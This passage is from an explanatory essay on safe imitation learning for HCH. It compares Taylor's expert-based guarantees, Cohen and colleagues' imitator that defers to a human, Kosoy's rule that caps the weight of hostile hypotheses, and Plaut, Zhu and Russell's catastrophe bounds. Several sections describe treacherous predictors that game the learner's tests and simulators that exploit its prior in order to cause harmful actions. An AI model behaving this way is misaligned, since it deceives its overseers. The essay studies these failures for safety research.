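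Another experiment is closer to the example with "a" and "b", since the right answer depends on how two parts fit together. The task is to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The string 01111 contains a run of four 1s and 11200 a run of two, but joined they contain a run of six. A rule that picks the longer of the two sub-answers returns four. The trained model was highly accurate overall, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run within a part. Discarding the wrongly assembled examples did not help, since no remaining example contained such a run.

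Shin and colleagues also tested language models on questions that take two to four steps to answer, such as what year the person who issued a certain proclamation died. In the first round, only 45% of the smallest model's assembled answers were correct, and 65% of the largest model's. Training on them still improved all three models tested, while training on the models' direct answers helped little. Assembled answers are useful for training whenever they are more reliable than the model's direct answers. That is far easier to achieve than the precision Taylor wanted, and a model can keep improving this way while many of its answers are still wrong.

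## Does the guarantee for one person hold up?

In a note she later added to her post, Taylor withdraws most of her confidence in the guarantee for a single person. She calls even the looser expectation, that an AI would get within ε of a good prediction, "pretty sketchy". She thinks the number of human answers the method needs is a problem, and that the method depends on experts that reason perfectly, which no real program can do.

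Taylor refers to a separate analysis for the amount of data, but the K/ε² bound already shows part of the difficulty. The list of K experts has to be long enough to include a correct one. There are about a trillion 40-bit programs, and 40 bits is only five characters of ordinary text. A program that predicts a person well would be far longer, so if the list were sure to contain it, the bound would allow an impossibly large number of questions.

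### An expert that prepares for the test

Taylor's guarantee relies on the correct expert being Bayes-optimal, meaning that its probabilities take full account of everything that follows from its assumptions and the data. If it is, and the human is a random draw from its distribution, no rival with the same data can expect to score better on any group of questions. A real expert has limited computing power to divide among questions, so a rival can beat it on some of them by neglecting the rest.

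Suppose an honest expert spends the same computing power on every question and always gives the person's actual answer a probability of 0.8. A hostile expert spends nearly all its computing power on bookkeeping questions, where it gives the actual answer 0.95. The first few hundred questions happen to be about bookkeeping. With ε at 0.1, the experts disagree enough for the learner to ask the person, and each answer adds 0.04 to the honest expert's penalty and 0.0025 to the hostile one's. After 150 questions the totals are 6 and about 0.4, and the learner drops the honest expert. Someone then asks whether to approve an irreversible payment. The honest expert would have given "no" a probability of 0.8. The hostile expert gives "yes" 0.99, and the learner repeats this prediction without asking the person, because no remaining expert disagrees.

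This does not contradict the theorems on KWIK learning, because they assume that one expert is close to the truth on every question, and neither expert here is. The problem can arise even if the early questions are not one-sided. The system in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* tests the experts only where they disagree, so a hostile expert that can easily imitate its rival on other topics can limit the test to the topic it has prepared. Taylor wrote that she did not know what kind of analysis could still establish ε-accuracy.

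### Capping the probability of rare answers

Even if the guarantee held, it would allow rare disasters. With ε at 0.02, the learner may assign a probability of almost 1% to a dangerous answer that has zero probability under the correct expert. In a tree with 1,000 such calls, that answer would turn up about ten times.

Taylor credits Christiano with a rule that prevents this. For each answer, the learner takes the lowest probability that any credible expert gives it, then scales the results up so that they add to 100%. Suppose one expert gives 60% to "accept", 39% to "refuse" and 1% to something dangerous, while another gives 50%, 50% and 0%. The minima are 50%, 39% and 0%, which add up to 89%. Dividing by 0.89 gives about 56%, 44% and 0%, so the learner never gives the dangerous answer, and no answer's probability is more than about 1.12 times what either expert gave it.

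In general, the rule aims for

Q(y) ≤ (1 + ε) P_k(y)

for every answer y, where Q is the learner's prediction and P_k the correct expert's. This holds if the correct expert is among the credible ones and the minima add up to at least 1/(1 + ε). The drawback is that any credible expert can veto an answer, including the right one, by giving it a probability of zero. If the experts disagree completely, all the minima are zero and there is nothing to scale up. Taylor did not think that the rule changed her analysis much, and it does nothing for an honest expert that the learner has already dropped.

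### Asking the human with the leftover probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the same minimum without scaling it up to sum to 1. In the example, their imitator would accept with probability 0.50, refuse with probability 0.39, and defer to the human with probability 0.11. The dangerous answer can then occur only if the human gives it. A hostile model that assigns low probability to good answers can make the imitator defer more often, but cannot make the imitator act badly.

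Their setting is broader than question answering. A demonstrator, here the human, acts in an environment that responds to each action, and the imitator tries to act as the demonstrator would. The environment never restarts, whereas earlier theory assumed that it did, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Even with restarts, small errors can grow quickly, because one mistake leads to situations that the demonstrator would never have reached. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell for imitators trained only by watching the demonstrator. If such an imitator errs at a rate of ε in the demonstrator's own situations, its total error over T steps can reach T²ε. To guarantee a total error of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, ε could be no more than one in a hundred million.

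The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. It ranks the models by current weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose. The imitator then takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any plausible model assigns to it. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator.

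Cohen and colleagues assume realizability: the true demonstrator must be on the list. If its prior weight is w, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. Their bound on asking is

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. This does not cap the number of questions as KWIK learning does. If θ shrank as 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would stay below 3, but the expected number of questions after T steps would be about 2√T and would keep growing. In a tree that ends in 2⁹⁹ calls, like Christiano's for counting 100-digit binary primes, that would mean more than 10¹⁵ questions. Training therefore never quite ends, and there is no point at which developers could freeze the imitator and use it as Ĥ without a human on call.

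In a small simulation, the method does much better than its bound. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, and a client quits if there is strong evidence that the choices no longer follow their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which call for a recommendation, it queried the employee about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for a run of this length.

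Under the main theorem, a bad event that would be extremely unlikely if the human acted throughout is also unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the true model stays plausible and the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. This bound is also weak. In a very favourable case, with two possible actions, 1,000 steps, a true model that starts with half the weight, and α at 0.05, it falls below 100% only for events that the human would cause with a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰. The guarantee is much stronger for actions that the human would never take. As long as the true model is plausible, the minimum probability across the plausible models is zero for these actions, so the imitator never takes them either.

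This approach also gets Taylor's example with "a" and "b" right. Each model describes one particular human, whereas Taylor's experts each describe a distribution over possible humans. One model answers 0 to "a" and 1 to "b", and the other does the reverse. For "a", each answer has a minimum probability of zero across the two models, so the imitator asks. The reply rules out one model, which lets the imitator predict "b" correctly. Given realizability and enough questions, correlations stop being a problem because the imitator learns what the actual human is like. But it has to ask about every unknown trait that affects an answer, including which charity Hugh prefers.

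Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They also cannot offer general advice on choosing α, which requires an estimate of w. The theorem doesn't resolve Taylor's worry about limited reasoners either, because it assumes that the imitator can run an exact model of the human, and she was asking about an AI that cannot.

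### How many questions can hostile hypotheses force?

Cohen announced the work in 2021 in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of keeping a trained system from pursuing goals of its own, and Cohen's solution was to have the system ask for help whenever plausible models disagree. Christiano replied that a similar approach might allow a sufficiently faithful simulation of HCH, given unlimited computing power. By then he thought HCH was probably not aligned, but he still considered such a simulation worth achieving.

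He was concerned about the number of questions, and gave a case in which the learner must ask about every decision. In a version with five hypotheses, all start with equal weight and one is true. On four of five decisions, one false hypothesis gives a wrong answer and the other four hypotheses give the right one. On the remaining decision, the four false hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer and only the true one is right. The split is four to one on every decision, so the learner cannot identify the dangerous one and must ask about all five. With N hypotheses it must ask N times, which is the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior weight.

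Cohen pointed out that the splits change as answers rule out hypotheses, but agreed with the conclusion and added that the paper's bound was worse. If α is a fixed fraction of w, that bound grows as 1/w⁴. Christiano thought the weight of the true model of a person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), in which case even 1/w questions would be hopeless.

Cohen considered the example an unrealistic description of early learning. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that outweighed the true one would have predicted something else. Each observation would roughly halve the number of these rivals, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Later, the surviving rivals might all be treacherous models, which are capable but err on purpose, each at a different moment. The true model's weight would then depend on how it compares with these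 models, and would be much larger than at the start.

Christiano also asked what it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's. He thought that the number of questions the human answers must grow at least as fast as 1/ε, and that HCH might need an ε near 1/N, where N is now the number of calls, because the factors multiply across calls. If each call can inflate the probability of an answer by 12%, a thousand calls can inflate the probability of a particular set of answers by a factor of about 10⁴⁹. With ε at 1/1,000, the total factor is at most about 2.7. But 1/ε is then 1,000, so the human would have to answer about as many questions as the tree contains, and could do the AI's work instead.

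Christiano suggested that the problem might be avoided if the predictors updated on what the human would have said elsewhere in the tree, so that the bound applied to the whole tree instead of to each call. This seems to bring back the correlations that Taylor had given up on. Christiano had not thought about the problem in years and asked Cohen whether the idea was feasible.

### Limiting the weight of hostile hypotheses

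Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, proposed a rule that requires asking the human far fewer questions if hostile hypotheses have little prior weight. In the simplest version, every question has two possible answers, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. Let m be an upper limit on the combined prior weight of the hostile hypotheses, and q a lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below q. For each question, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each answer. It gives an answer if that answer's total exceeds the other's by more than m, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other answer. Otherwise, it asks the human.

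A lead of more than m is safe because the hostile hypotheses could not have created it, as Cohen spelled out in a reply. Without them, the same answer would still have won. When the learner does ask, the two sides are nearly equal, so the human's answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log(1/m) questions, the total is down to around m. From then on, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least q, which can happen only about m/q times. The number of questions is therefore

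O(log(1/m) + m/q).

If q is one in a million and m is 1/1,024, this comes to about 10 + 977 questions, compared with a million under the 1/q rule. Christiano's example has no such reduction, because nearly all the weight is on hostile hypotheses and m/q is N − 1.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for humans whose answers are deterministic. For humans whose answers vary, he expected the number to grow as (m/q)², because hostile hypotheses could then shift the probabilities slightly. Cohen was a little less sure that the result would extend so easily, because probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, which cannot happen when each one is exactly 0 or 1.

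The larger disagreement was about the size of m/q. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At one question per second, 2¹⁰⁰ questions would take about 4 × 10²² years.

His concern is the hypothesis that someone is simulating the learner's observations. Suppose the prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions. The true hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics and specify which part of the universe the learner is observing. A simulator who wants to influence important decisions will pick places where an AI is about to make one, so the simulation hypothesis can specify the location more briefly. Each bit saved doubles its weight relative to the true hypothesis, so a saving of 100 bits would multiply its relative weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

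Kosoy at first argued that m/q could be this large only if we were very probably living in such a simulation, but withdrew the argument. She then sketched a different prior that doesn't penalise the length of the location's specification, up to a generous limit, so a shorter specification has no advantage. Christiano found this approach frightening, because an attacker could exploit any other flaw in the prior. Kosoy replied that most flaws would not help an attacker. A biased prior favours simulators from universes that fit the bias, and she argued that these simulators would tend to share the bias and choose their targets accordingly, which would make them worse at imitating the real world. Christiano preferred a learner that could notice whatever an attacker inside one of its hypotheses might notice, so that nobody had to find every flaw in advance.

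He also doubted that the method suited neural networks. Training a network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and an efficient system will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Comparing all the plausible hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by m/q. Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible hypotheses at once, though she had only ideas about how to build them.

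An ensemble of separately trained networks is a crude version of this. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which the imitator was more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator whenever ensemble members disagreed enough. But an ensemble cannot catch mistakes that all its members share.

### Avoiding catastrophe without matching the person

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, sets a different goal. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given no earlier catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent does not have to copy the mentor's habits if other actions are equally safe. It could choose either charity for Hugh if neither choice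 would be catastrophic.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without further assumptions, an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Then both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall in safety relative to the mentor approach zero as the run gets longer. The result uses a class of policies instead of a list of weighted models, but it still assumes realizability because the mentor must belong to the class.

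The guarantee also assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar inputs. This is plausible for a robot that sees nearly the same scene twice, but harder to justify for written questions. For example, "Should I cancel the payment?" and "Should I not cancel the payment?" look almost identical but need opposite answers.

Multiplying payoffs accounts directly for risk that accumulates over many steps, but the model describes one agent acting in sequence. Applying it to HCH would require defining the payoff of a single answer deep in the tree, and the danger of that answer depends on how the predicted people above it use it.
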